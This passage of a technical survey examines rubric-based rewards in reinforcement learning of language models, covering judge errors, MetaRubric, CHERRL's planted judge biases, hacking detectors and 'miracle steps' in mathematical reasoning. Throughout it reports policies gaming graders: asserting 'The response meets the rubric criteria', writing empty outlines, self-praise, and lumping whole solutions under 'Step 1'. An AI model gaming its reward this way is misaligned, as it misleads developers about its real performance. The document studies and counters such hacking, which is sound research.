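where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a group of eight, this gives 86% for an answer whose distance from the mean equals $\sigma$ and 70% for one at half that distance. Answers near the average are the easiest to misjudge, and most answers in a group are near the average.

Vacuous credit is worse than random error of the same size because random error partly cancels out over many groups. If a judge regularly accepts "guidelines differ by region" as a question about location, training keeps pushing the policy towards that kind of sentence.

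Program-based checks of mathematical results seem to cause far fewer reversals. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, replaced one of four such checkers with another on about 25,000 groups of eight answers. For any pair of checkers, at most 0.83% of the groups contained an answer whose advantage changed sign. One reason is that all eight answers had the same reward in about two thirds of the groups, so those groups had no sign to reverse. The checkers may also share mistakes, which this comparison can't detect.

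### Crediting only what the answer contains

MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's training method, asks the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion. Satisfaction measures whether the answer fulfils the requirement, coverage whether it contains the required information or action, and support whether the answer and the permitted evidence back this up. The answer's credit for the criterion is whichever score is lowest:

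$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction}, \text{coverage}, \text{support})$$

For the stent question, a judge might still give satisfaction a 1, but the answer never asks where the patient lives, so coverage should be 0 and the credit is then 0. Coverage alone isn't enough either, because an answer that states the wrong sample size for a study covers the topic but fails on satisfaction.

Two further terms apply to the whole answer. A cap, $U^{\text{sup}}$, limits the rubric score to the judge's rating of how well the evidence supports all the answer's claims. A quality score, $Q$, is the lowest of its ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. The rubric reward is

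$$R^{\text{rub}} = \min(\text{rubric score}, U^{\text{sup}}) \cdot \frac{1+Q}{2}$$

An answer with a rubric score of 0.8, support of 0.6 and quality of 0.5 therefore gets 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and padding can reduce the reward by at most half.

Taking the minimum of the three scores helps only if the judge makes different mistakes on each. A judge that credits the answer with a question about location that isn't there when it rates satisfaction may do the same when it rates coverage, particularly since one call produces all the scores.

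MetaRubric therefore adds a check that doesn't use the judge. A small reader model, Qwen3-1.7B, gets multiple-choice questions about facts from the reference and has to choose the right options using only the policy's answer. For example, one reference says that a patient should return if symptoms don't improve within another 2–3 days. The reader must pick this period over 24–48 hours, 5–7 days and the end of a 10-day course of treatment. If the policy wrote only "come back if you don't feel better", the reader would have to guess. For training, Fan and Yoon kept only questions that the reader got wrong without seeing an answer. MetaRubric multiplies the weighted share of correct choices by 0.3 and adds the result to the rubric reward.

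The method also pairs each prompt with a version in which one relevant fact differs, such as the patient being 60 instead of 40. Each version has its own rubric, so a generic reply that would suit both patients misses the criteria that depend on age. Between stages of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. It also rewrites vague criteria, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location".

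### What the repair achieved

Fan and Yoon compared MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and several variants, including Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the group's spread. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts. The HealthBench Hard figures are for its accuracy criteria, as graded by GPT-5.5.

| Model | Test | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
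| Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | PubMedQA | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | PubMedQA | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench Hard | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | HealthBench Hard | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, where neither padding nor vague assurances can earn credit. It also gained 1.3 to 3.8 points on two tests with dental X-rays. But Dr. GRPO achieved most of the PubMedQA gain without any change to the judge. MetaRubric led Dr. GRPO by only 0.4 to 1.8 points, or two to nine of the 500 test questions, and each training configuration ran only once. Nobody has tested whether combining MetaRubric's reward with Dr. GRPO would add to the gain.

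According to the ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, most of the improvement comes from the changing rubric. The figures below are for the Qwen3-4B models. Scores for the two ablations are the full method's scores minus the reported drops.

| Version | HealthBench Hard | Dental X-ray questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |
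| Satisfaction score only, no support cap | 11.80 | 23.76 |
| Rubric wording and weights fixed | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| New run on the final rubric, with no further changes | 9.04 | 21.78 |

Removing the evidence checks lowered the two test scores by 1.22 and 2.59 points, while holding the rubric fixed lowered them by 3.17 and 4.40. The fixed-rubric version scored below ordinary GRPO on both tests, even though it kept the minimum rule, the reader and the paired prompts. The evidence checks therefore seem to help only when combined with a changing rubric, although some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The reader's contribution is unknown because none of the ablations removed it and the PubMedQA runs didn't use it.

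Fan and Yoon also don't report a deletion test with the repaired judge. The better scores are consistent with less credit for content that is not in the answer, but they don't measure it.

### Claims of compliance

A policy can also earn credit by stating that its answer deserves it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw this on RubricHub's science questions in *OPD Before RL*. They first trained a small Qwen2.5 model to imitate answers written by a larger model that could see the rubrics, then trained it with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the judge.

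After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. One question asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The policy described a derivation without giving one, added "The response meets the rubric criteria", and received full marks. Another policy wrote out formulas and received 0.648.

The mean score of 4,096 such answers was 0.8297. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the 3,082 flagged answers, telling it to ignore bare claims and to quote supporting text for each point about content. The mean for all 4,096 answers fell to 0.4224, and then to 0.4040 after they removed credit where the quoted text was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Over both steps, the flagged answers lost 0.57 on average.

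About 96% of the drop came from the regrading, so the judge could recognise most of the empty claims once its instructions mentioned them. A policy trained against those instructions might still find claims they don't cover. The original judge had also stopped providing a useful signal in 41.2% of the groups. All eight answers in those groups had full marks, so the rubric reward couldn't separate a real derivation from a claimed one.

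The claims may have come from the example answers. The larger model was told to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and it may have praised its own work in some answers anyway. In another run, Wang and colleagues dropped the instruction to maximise the score, and the policy instead learned to write outlines containing instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" but no example. An outline of why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting earned 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a rule for spotting outlines flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

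Preparing the small model with on-policy distillation largely avoided both tricks. In this method, the small model writes its own answers and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. After 600 steps of GRPO from this start, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the mean only from 0.894 to 0.889. The two preparations differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that copied phrases caused the problem. The gap between them was also much smaller in the main comparison, where GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under similar instructions. In that comparison, 7-billion-parameter policies scored 0.815 after imitation and 0.829 after distillation.

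*AdvancedIF* (2025) had already reported answers containing lines such as "all instructions are followed" during training on complex instructions. Its reward was not a weighted sum, so the exploit doesn't depend on adding up criteria. The project trained a better judge, raising the F1 score against human verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728. It also added two criteria to every rubric, one of which required the answer to be free of artifacts such as long self-evaluations. Together these changes stopped the behaviour in its experiments.

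### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which mistakes a judge will make or when a policy will start to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this by planting a known mistake. Its test environment, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer. The policy sees only the total, but the experimenters can follow both parts.

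They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with one of four features in each run: particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed format. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking. The exceptions were warm tone on VerInstruct and fixed format on HealthBench, probably because the policy rarely wrote that way on those tasks, so there was little to reinforce.

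They define hacking as starting when the gap between the total and clean rewards passes one threshold and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature passes another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
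| HealthBench | Phrases like "feel free" | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words like "empower" | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in bad answers. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and took longest to spread, which makes sense because training for quality initially works against a habit found mainly in bad answers. The pattern is only suggestive because there were just six runs, and the ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is overall. Hacking also started earlier when the bonus was larger. For "feel free", it started at step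 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

Once hacking started, the feature usually spread quickly. The three-part format was the exception, perhaps because it is harder to write. When prompted for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise started last but hurt performance the most. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, while those rewarded for warm tone and "feel free" scored 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above the untrained model. A policy can evidently learn a harmless closing phrase and still improve somewhat.

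### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

The same experiments can also test detectors, because the approximate start of hacking is known. The CHERRL researchers built an agent that reads the training logs, including the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean rewards or the planted feature. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what feature the policy is exploiting, and measures how common that feature is at different steps to narrow down when it began to spread.

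| Detector | Total error over six runs, in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| CHERRL agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Fixed checks of 16 steps with Qwen3.5-plus | 217 on the three detected runs | 3 |

The agent was off by an average of 20 steps per run and cost about five cents. Most of its error came from the three-part format, which spread so gradually that the estimate still fell within the range of plausible starts. The agent did better than Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same underlying model, which suggests that the search procedure itself helped. A friendly closing line looks harmless until someone notices that almost every answer now has one. The fixed checks judged each sampled step separately and missed half of the runs.

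However, all six test runs contained reward hacking, and the evaluation left out the two runs without it, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent also worked on the logs of completed runs, which helps a developer choose an earlier checkpoint but doesn't prevent the wasted training.

Other researchers are trying to predict hacking before training begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a few smaller training runs to forecast when detectable hacking will become dominant in a new coding run. Its forecasts of the median starting step have a relative error of 11.3%. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) addresses the same problem for language-model judges.

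## Right answers reached by unsound steps

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which happens to be correct. A binary grader gives this solution full marks, and training then reinforces the false method as strongly as a proper derivation. The best argument for partial credit is that binary grading rewards unsound work like this, which a grader can detect only by checking the steps.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2025) calls a right answer with unsound reasoning a false positive. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on about 9,000 mathematics problems, with a binary reward for the final answer. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that predicts the expected reward with a second network instead of averaging over a group. They then collected 680 solutions, four for each of 170 problems from four benchmarks.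 Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of error types, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics checked the solutions and refined the list.

| Error type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | 21 |
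| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after a confused passage that doesn't lead there | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These errors vary in seriousness. Many teachers would forgive a missing "x ≠ 0", but a miracle step leaves out the derivation the problem asks for. Annotators found that 152 of the 403 right answers they checked from this model (38%) were unsound, but that figure includes the forgivable errors.

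### Recalled answers

A model could write a miracle step because it can produce the answer without deriving it. To test this, Yuan and colleagues had the trained model answer without any working and listed its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was on the list for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other kinds of false positive.

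The difference is consistent with recall, but it would also appear if miracle steps were more common on problems with easily guessed answers, such as small whole numbers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this. The abstract of the 2026 ACL conference version refers to "answer-recall shortcuts", with memorisation as one example. The sample may also be small. If the probe used only the 21 miracle steps in the table, a gap of 20 points is about four cases.

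Other experiments suggest that the written steps don't always produce the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cut models' reasoning short and checked whether their answers changed. On some tasks the answers hardly changed, and training on final answers did not generally make them depend more on the reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about supplied texts, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer. In one example, the model used a memorised fact instead of the text.

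### Does training on final answers cause the problem?

Yuan and colleagues describe false positives as reward hacking, but they did not compare the trained model with the untrained one, so their data can't show that training made unsound solutions more common.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B check the right answers of three models before any further training, and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of those answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers, its accuracy rose but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%, so unsound right answers became more frequent too.

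There is also a reason to expect improvement. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that binary rewards favour sound reasoning on average, provided that it reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let $p$ be the share of sound solutions, $\alpha$ the probability that a sound solution has the right answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for an unsound one. In large groups, the expected advantages under GRPO are

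$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose half of the solutions are sound, and 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones have the right answer. The expected advantage is then +0.61 for a sound solution and −0.61 for an unsound one. However, an unsound solution with the right answer gets the same positive advantage as a sound solution with the right answer.

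Recall weakens this effect. If recall lets the model reach the correct answer in 85% of its unsound solutions, the expected advantages shrink to about +0.08 and −0.08. The binary reward therefore discourages unsound reasoning least on problems where miracle steps are easiest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce bad reasoning where their assumption fails.

Their measurements mostly support the theorem. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on final answers, and counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and reasoning that an automatic checker accepted. The trained model did better on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school competition, for any number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems appeared after the original model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised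 them. The gains were less clear on two older benchmarks and absent on a third, which contains many physics problems.

In the same experiments, the model after 180 steps answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of the solutions still had flawed reasoning. With binary rewards, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right, but a score for the reasoning could still separate the sound solutions from the unsound ones.

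*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) continues the dispute over whether training creates such behaviour or the model already had it. The paper studies checkers that accept certain wrong answers, and recommends that developers find out whether the model already gives those answers to many different questions.

Stronger models make these mistakes too, though less often. Yuan and colleagues collected 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only by unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, four by unsound reasoning, while o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 by unsound reasoning. The annotators noted that o4-mini's solutions were very short and may have left out steps, making its reasoning look worse. Because the questions were selected for being prone to false positives, these rates don't apply to ordinary problems.

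In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on hard physics questions. Of 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained an error, but only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. Most of the others had errors in side remarks, in abandoned attempts, or in calculations that didn't change the result. For models at this level, treating every right answer that contains an error as lucky would greatly overestimate how many are.

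### A rubric for the derivation

To reward sound reasoning directly, Yuan and colleagues replaced the binary reward with a score from 0 to 10. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, guided by the error types. A rubric may require the solution to check that a divisor isn't zero, or to link each step explicitly to the next, which a miracle step doesn't do.

Gemini wrote the rubrics from the problems, without a reference solution. The reference answers were used only to filter out problems that Gemini got wrong. Gemini was also told to write rubrics that accept any valid method, and was given the example of a proof that four given points form a square. One point goes to a statement of what the proof must show, six to the calculations, and three to the conclusion and its justification. The proof may use sides, angles or diagonals, but it has to establish enough properties. Four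 equal sides alone don't earn full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus.

Matching steps against a reference is less flexible than scoring without one. But a scorer without a reference is not given the right answer, and so deducts points for a wrong result only after finding the mistake.

Calling Gemini throughout training would have been expensive. Yuan and colleagues therefore had it score a set of sample solutions and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to reproduce the scores. This scorer, the rubric reward model, reads the problem, the rubric and the solution, writes an analysis, and gives a total. It earned a reward during its own training for coming close to Gemini's score:

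$$R = 1 - \frac{|s_{\text{pred}} - s_{\text{target}}|}{10}$$

A prediction of 7 where Gemini gave 9 earns 0.8. People checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores against the rubrics and disagreed with only 19.

The finished scorer detected false positives with an F1 score of 0.69. A similar-sized model given the six error types but no rubric scored 0.55, and an existing model that rates individual steps scored 0.38. The share of unsound solutions fell from 98.2% at a score of 0 to 17.6% at a score of 10. A policy could therefore get full marks for some unsound solutions before learning anything about the scorer's weaknesses.

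### What the rubric changed

The policy trained on these scores did better on all four benchmarks, with the largest reported gain on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Verified Pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini-2.5-Pro accepts. Standard Pass@1024 requires only a right answer.

| AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric scores |
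|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| At least one right answer with accepted reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The verified score rose 36 points partly because the rubric-trained policy found right answers to many more problems, not only because it reasoned better on problems that both policies could answer. Rare successes also count heavily in this measure. A policy that writes a sound solution once in 1,000 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024. The gain shows that the policy can produce sound solutions to more problems, but it doesn't show how sound a typical answer is.

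Yuan and colleagues also counted the errors in right answers from both policies.

| Error type | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 | −22% |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 | +76% |

Miracle steps fell the most, as one would hope from rubrics that require a link between steps. However, the count excludes every solution to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, because Yuan and colleagues wanted to study errors that the rubric could correct. Any flaws in those solutions are ones the rubric missed, and a policy trained on the rubric has no incentive to avoid them, so the exclusion probably makes the improvement look larger than it was.

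The annotators' own verdicts, which don't have this exclusion, show a much smaller change. With four attempts per question, the policy trained on final answers reached 251 right answers by sound steps and 152 by unsound ones. The rubric-trained policy reached 304 by sound steps and 153 by unsound ones. The unsound share fell from 37.7% to 33.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. On this evidence, rubric training added sound solutions without reducing the number of unsound ones. The counts above suggest that the mix of errors may still have shifted towards harmless ones.

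Yuan and colleagues explain the increase in harmless errors as a side effect of fuller derivations. In one of their examples, the same transformation has moved a point six times, and the problem asks where the point started. The transformation consists of three operations, and applying it twice returns any point to its original position. The policy trained on final answers mistook each operation for a whole transformation, so it undid only two of the six moves. It still got the right answer because two, like six, is even. The rubric-trained policy proved that two moves cancel, gave the right answer, and then made a sign error in an optional check. The rubric-trained policy's solution is clearly better, but both count as false positives.

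This explanation is plausible and matches the pattern in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where the extra errors came with the extra text. Counting errors per step would test it, but Yuan and colleagues don't report that figure.

Their defence against the charge of padding is weaker. The rubric-trained policy wrote longer solutions, and they argue that it wasn't using length to exploit the scorer, because length and verified correctness had a correlation of −0.24. But padding works if longer solutions get higher rubric scores, and this correlation doesn't involve those scores. Longer solutions that scored higher but were correct less often would be evidence of reward hacking. The negative correlation may also reflect harder problems, which tend to produce both longer solutions and more mistakes.

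### One model in several roles

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the scorer, and verified the final results. The policy could therefore have learned what Gemini scores highly as well as sound mathematics. The human labels give some reassurance. Gemini wrongly rejected 16% of the sound solutions from one policy and 17% from the other, so these errors did not favour the rubric-trained policy. It also caught 295 of the 304 solutions the annotators judged unsound. It erred mainly by being too strict, since the annotators accepted 93 of the 388 solutions it rejected. The annotators were allowed to consult language models, so their verdicts may not be entirely independent.

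Gemini saw the reference answer when it verified solutions, but this probably didn't help it much. In the physics experiment, Yeadon and colleagues found that knowing the right answer helped judges detect errors in solutions with wrong answers, but found no evidence that it helped them detect errors in solutions with right answers.

The gains may also come more from Gemini's mathematical ability than from the rubrics. A control in which Gemini scored solutions without a rubric would separate the two. Yuan and colleagues say this would cost too much, at about 200 calls per problem, but their estimate assumes one call for every step of ten solutions. Scoring each solution as a whole would take ten calls per problem.

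The scorer also stayed fixed while the policy changed. Yuan and colleagues worry that a fixed scorer may undervalue new but valid methods. The policy could also learn to produce whatever the scorer overvalues. *Checking the Checkers* lists an experiment in which the reward came from a model that rates reasoning steps, and a small policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31%. No such drop occurred here, but a run of 200 steps may be too short to rule it out.

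In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a verifier that gives proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 without a reference solution. Between rounds of training, they retrained it on new proofs in which errors were harder to find. A second check penalised the verifier for reporting errors that didn't exist. Expert graders found that the resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though this result can't show how much the retraining contributed.

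### Deducting points for flawed reasoning

Ding and colleagues provide the closest independent support for rewarding sound reasoning, and they use a simpler reward. A sound solution with a right answer gets 1, a flawed solution with a right answer gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −1. If a group of eight has one sound, two flawed and five wrong solutions, the mean reward is −0.5, so GRPO reinforces the flawed ones. With five sound, two flawed and one wrong, the mean is +0.5, so GRPO discourages them. The policy can therefore learn from shortcuts while it has little else to learn from, and training discourages them once it can solve the problem properly.

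They compared this reward with ordinary training on final answers, using Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test | Accuracy, final answers only | Accuracy, with deduction | Flawed share of right answers, final answers only | Flawed share, with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The gains did not require longer solutions, which makes sense because the deduction adds no points for extra material. The share of right answers reached by unsound steps barely fell on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test where a model can pick the right option without a full argument.

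The experiment has a confound similar to Yuan and colleagues' because Qwen3-32B both labelled the data for the flaw detector and measured the results. People checked a small sample of 20 right answers per test from each policy and found that the number of flawed solutions fell from 15 of 60 to 9 of 60. Accuracy, which doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the reasoning, rose on all three tests. A finer reward worked less well. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the share of correct steps before the first error, the policy learned to skip uncertain steps.

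## Sound steps that end in a wrong conclusion

A solution can follow sound steps and still reach a wrong result. One training problem in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. Suppose a rubric awards one point each for multiplying the equations, getting 12 on the right, expanding the left, setting the two sides equal, and reaching 10. A policy that does the first four and then adds the 2 instead of subtracting it gets 14. Adding up the points and dividing by five gives this solution a score of 0.8. It scores 0 under binary grading, or if the other points count only when the result is right.

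The effect on training depends on the rest of the group. The table shows four answers to the problem, with each answer's GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Answer | Plain sum | Binary | Gate on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four matching steps, result 14 | 0.8 (+0.63) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.73) |
| Four matching steps, result 10 | 1.0 (+1.26) | 1 (+1.00) | 1.0 (+1.70) |
| Solves for x and y separately, result 10 | 0.2 (−1.26) | 1 (+1.00) | 0.2 (−0.24) |
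| Two matching steps, wrong result | 0.4 (−0.63) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.73) |

The plain sum reinforces the answer 14 and discourages a valid solution that takes another route. The gate no longer reinforces 14, but it still discourages the valid solution unless the judge recognises equivalent steps. Binary grading gives all four attempts the correct sign, but it treats the near miss and the poor attempt alike. If all four answers had been wrong, only the plain sum would have given a training signal, and it would have favoured the attempt with the most matching steps.

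That preference helps if the steps bring the policy closer to solving the problem. But multiplying the equations is a standard move for problems of this type, and a policy can learn to write that step without being able to continue. The step earns the same points whether the policy recited it or reasoned its way to it.

In practice, wrong answers don't seem to earn most of the points. In 100 answers from the training runs of *Step-wise Rubric Rewards*, those with a correct result met 74.2% of the criteria for standard steps, compared with 24.7% for those with a wrong result. An answer like the one that reached 14 is therefore unusual, though GRPO can make a rare behavior common if it increases the reward.

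### Crediting each step separately

In the paper's sample of 1,000 solutions, 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were correct, and 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions were wrong. Half of the right-answer solutions (194 of 388) contained at least one wrong step. A reward for the whole answer reinforces or discourages all the steps in a solution together.

The 49.9% is probably too high, because the judge assumed that all earlier steps were correct. If a solution reaches 14 by mistake and then correctly doubles it to 28, the doubling counts as a correct step even though it makes no progress on the problem.

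*Step-wise Rubric Rewards* describes SRaR, a method that is meant to reward good steps while still penalising a wrong result. GPT-5 solved each of about 16,000 training problems several times. It then compared its right and wrong solutions and wrote criteria for standard steps, common mistakes and especially elegant ideas. During training, a judge decides which criteria apply to an answer and identifies the numbered step each one belongs to. The standard steps share 0.8 points, so each is worth 0.2 if there are four. The elegant ideas share 1.0 point, and the mistakes share a deduction of 1.0.

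The program adds up the points for each step and compares the total with the same-numbered step in the other answers. The final result enters separately. For a word (strictly, a token) in step $k$ of answer $i$, the advantage is

$$A = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the result, with a small part for formatting, and $d_{k,i}$ is the step's points. Each term has its own mean and spread. If every answer earns the same points at a step, the second term is zero, so an opening that the whole group recites earns nothing extra.

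The next table applies the formula to a group of eight correctly formatted answers, assuming that half of them meet a criterion at the step in question.

| Right results in the group | Good step, wrong result | Bad step, right result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | +1.00 | – |
| 2 of 8 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| 4 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of 8 | −0.73 | −0.42 |

On hard problems, SRaR reinforces good steps in failed solutions. It also reinforces bad steps in solutions that reach the right answer by luck, though less than a binary reward would. On easy problems, the penalty for a wrong result outweighs the credit for a good step.

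Training reinforces a step that fools the judge. The step term is on average as large as the result term, and in a group without a right answer it is the only signal. The paper therefore overstates its case when it argues that, because rubric scores never enter the mean and spread of the results, gaming the rubric cannot inflate an answer's overall advantage.

The tests were six mathematics benchmarks that check only final answers, so extra steps could not raise the scores directly. The binary baseline, DAPO, is a refined version of GRPO, and SRaR also uses DAPO's settings.

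| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Binary | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric score for the whole answer | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SRaR | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Rubric scores for whole answers beat binary grading by only 1.7 and 0.8 points, while SRaR beat it by 5.3 and 3.5. In programming, where unit tests check the result, SRaR's advantage nearly disappeared. It beat the binary reward by 1.9 points on one benchmark and by less than 0.2 on two others, and trailed it by 0.7 on the fourth.

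Further runs with the 8-billion-parameter model removed parts of the method.

| Version of SRaR | Average |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.5 |
| Result and rubric merged into one score | 72.1 |
| Only deductions for mistakes | 72.0 |
| Only points for standard steps | 71.4 |
| Only points for elegant ideas | 70.9 |
| No comparison of steps across answers | 56.8 |

Deducting points for common mistakes worked at least as well as adding points for good steps. This weakens the case for giving credit for matching steps, since most of the gain seems to come from directing feedback to the right place in the solution. Keeping the result separate from the rubric, which the paper presents as its protection against gaming, added only half a point.

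The last row shows reward hacking. Without the comparison across answers, criteria that every answer met still earned full points, and the program added those points to every word of the step that met them. The policy learned to write its entire solution, thousands of words long, under the heading "Step 1", so that every word received all of the credit.

### When step credit and results part

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards* also describes reward hacking under the whole-answer rubric. On the 2025 AIME problems, the policy trained this way averaged 25.4 self-correcting phrases per answer, such as "Wait, no", up from 0.9 before training. 48.1% of the policy's answers met the paper's definition of being stuck in loops, and only 24.2% of those were correct. Many ran out of space before giving a result. SRaR reduced the share of looping answers to 26.5%.

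The paper's explanation is that visible effort raises the rubric score. But the untrained model looped even more often, in 56.8% of its answers, and the comparison leaves out the policy trained on binary rewards. Reinforcement learning may therefore encourage self-correction even without a rubric. Adding self-correction phrases to finished answers would directly test whether the judge awards more points for them.

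*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a clearer case, from training a model to write critiques. One reward measured how well the model's critiques matched human ones, and another measured the outcome. When the matching reward counted only the share of human points that the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques and did worse on benchmarks. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises unmatched critiques, but late in training the model began to repeat the same critiques. The matching reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first.

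### Discounting points that lack support

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* examines how criteria depend on one another. In one example, a patient has leg cramps and a potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L. One criterion requires the answer to explain that this level is normal, and another requires it to conclude that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause. If an answer states the conclusion without the explanation, or after misreading the level, simply adding up the points still gives credit for the conclusion. The paper uses the term "false credit propagation" for cases where a criterion adds points or deductions although the condition that would justify them is missing.

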